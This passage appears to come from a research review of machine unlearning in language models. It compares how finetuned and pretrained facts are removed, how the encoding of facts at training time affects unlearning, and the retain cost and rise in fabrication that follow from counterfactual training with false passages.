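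*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared matched pairs of real and synthetic faces, and of real and fictitious landmarks. It found that finetuned knowledge disappears faster in such models. The paper suggests that invented facts are relatively isolated, while pretrained ones are connected to other useful knowledge.

The halves of each pair differ in two ways, since one is real and pretrained while the other is invented and finetuned. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) used only real facts. Its benchmark, DUAL, contains 28,600 facts from Wikidata, each rated by how well known it is. When the model was finetuned on the forget set before unlearning, it forgot more smoothly and kept 10% to 50% more of its other knowledge. Unlearning pretrained facts directly was unstable, and the model tended either to relearn them or to lose other knowledge.

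So finetuning seems to matter even when the facts are real. But the model in this experiment may have stored the same fact twice, once in pretraining and again in finetuning. Smooth forgetting could mean that the method removed the newer copy and left the older one hidden. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would be a good way to check.

Finetuned facts aren't always easy to remove, however. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied how they presented facts about invented people during finetuning, then applied the same unlearning methods. One method was gradient ascent. The other trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and moves the weights in the opposite direction:

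θ_new = θ − α(θ_copy − θ),

where α sets the size of the move. As they increased the strength of each method, they plotted how much the model remembered of the forget set and the retain set. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the method removes both at the same rate, and higher if it mainly removes the forget set.

The score was usually 0.6 or more when the model had learned each fact from its own short text, but almost always close to 0.5 when it had learned several facts from one passage and had to forget only some of them. In that case, the methods could hardly remove one fact without removing the others. They did better when the forget set included every fact in a passage, or when each fact had its own sentence.

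Facts were also harder to remove if the model had learned them in three wordings instead of one, and easier to remove if only the retain set had three wordings. When both sets had three, unlearning worked better than when both had one. Three wordings meant three texts per fact, so some of these effects could come from repetition.

This gives another explanation for the difference between finetuned and pretrained facts. Each random birthday was a single isolated statement, while a model usually learns real facts from long passages that mix many facts. The form of the text may matter as much as the stage of training. Wu and colleagues tested only finetuned models, so they can't separate the two effects. Doing so would require inserting the same invented facts into pretraining and finetuning, in the same wording and the same number of times, and then trying to remove them.

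The findings suggest that the KCFs in the 2024 Outlandish set are easier to remove in one respect and harder in another. All the associations in a KCF are false, so a researcher would want to remove the whole paragraph, which is easier than removing only part of it. But the model saw about 200 rewordings of that paragraph, which should make it harder to remove.

### Using fabricated answers to remove real ones

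Some unlearning methods use invented facts to make a model forget, rather than to test whether it has forgotten. For example, counterfactual tuning trains a model to give a false birthplace for Stephen King, in the hope that the new answer will displace the old one. This essentially injects KCFs about real people.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared this approach with others. They used RWKU, a benchmark with 200 real public figures as targets, and extended it into a version called RWKU+. To measure the damage to other knowledge, they divide the loss of accuracy on the retain set by the loss on the forget set:

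retain cost = Δ_retain ÷ Δ_forget.

They also used HaluEval, a separate test of how often a model makes things up. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Retain cost | HaluEval (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92.3% | 92.1% | – | 70.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 65.7% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 66.2% |
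| Preference for refusals | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 91.8% |
| False passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 38.2% |
| AltPO (false answers) | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 45.4% |

Training on false passages did more damage to the knowledge the model should have kept than to the knowledge it should have lost. AltPO was the best at making the model forget the targeted knowledge, but it also did a lot of damage elsewhere.

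Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to knowledge the model should keep to contradictions among the false texts. Many methods invent each text separately, so one may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London. The researchers compared the gradients from pairs of texts about the same person. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for fewer than 10% of the pairs of true texts, but for nearly half of the pairs of false texts. Such texts partly cancel each other's effect, and the model changes a great deal without settling on one answer.

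To remove the contradictions, they wrote one consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and replaced any that didn't match the profile. This almost eliminated the opposing gradients. In a new set of training runs, forget-set accuracy was 37.6% with consistent passages and 48.8% with the usual ones, while retain-set accuracy was about 57% with both.

Consistency only partly solved the problem. If the starting accuracies were the same as in the table, the retain cost fell from 0.80 to 0.65, which is still about twice that of NPO. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, also fell from 47.5% to 44.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few contradictory passages spoil the result, because the model forgot much less when 10% of the passages came from the old set. But it also kept more of its other knowledge, and the retain cost was 0.69, close to the 0.65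 without any old passages.

The other problem is that the models made up more answers on unrelated subjects. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to state falsehoods about some people learns a general habit of fabrication. The HaluEval scores fit this explanation, but these models had also lost much of their real knowledge, which could by itself cause wrong answers. The test may also favour refusals, since the model trained to refuse scored higher than the original. In a second model, Mistral-7B, however, refusal training lowered the score by 10.4 points, almost as much as the false passages did (11.3 points). Two other methods that used false answers lowered it by 25 and 48 points, so the problem doesn't seem specific to Llama.

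AltPO is also one of the three methods that scored above 0.9 on every TOFU forget set. TOFU's model utility score combines answer probabilities, word overlap and truth ratios, and does not directly measure how often a model fabricates answers to other questions. Gupta and colleagues used a smaller model than Ye and colleagues, so their results aren't directly comparable. Running HaluEval on the models from the TOFU experiment would show whether replacing facts about two invented authors has the same side effect as replacing facts about real people.
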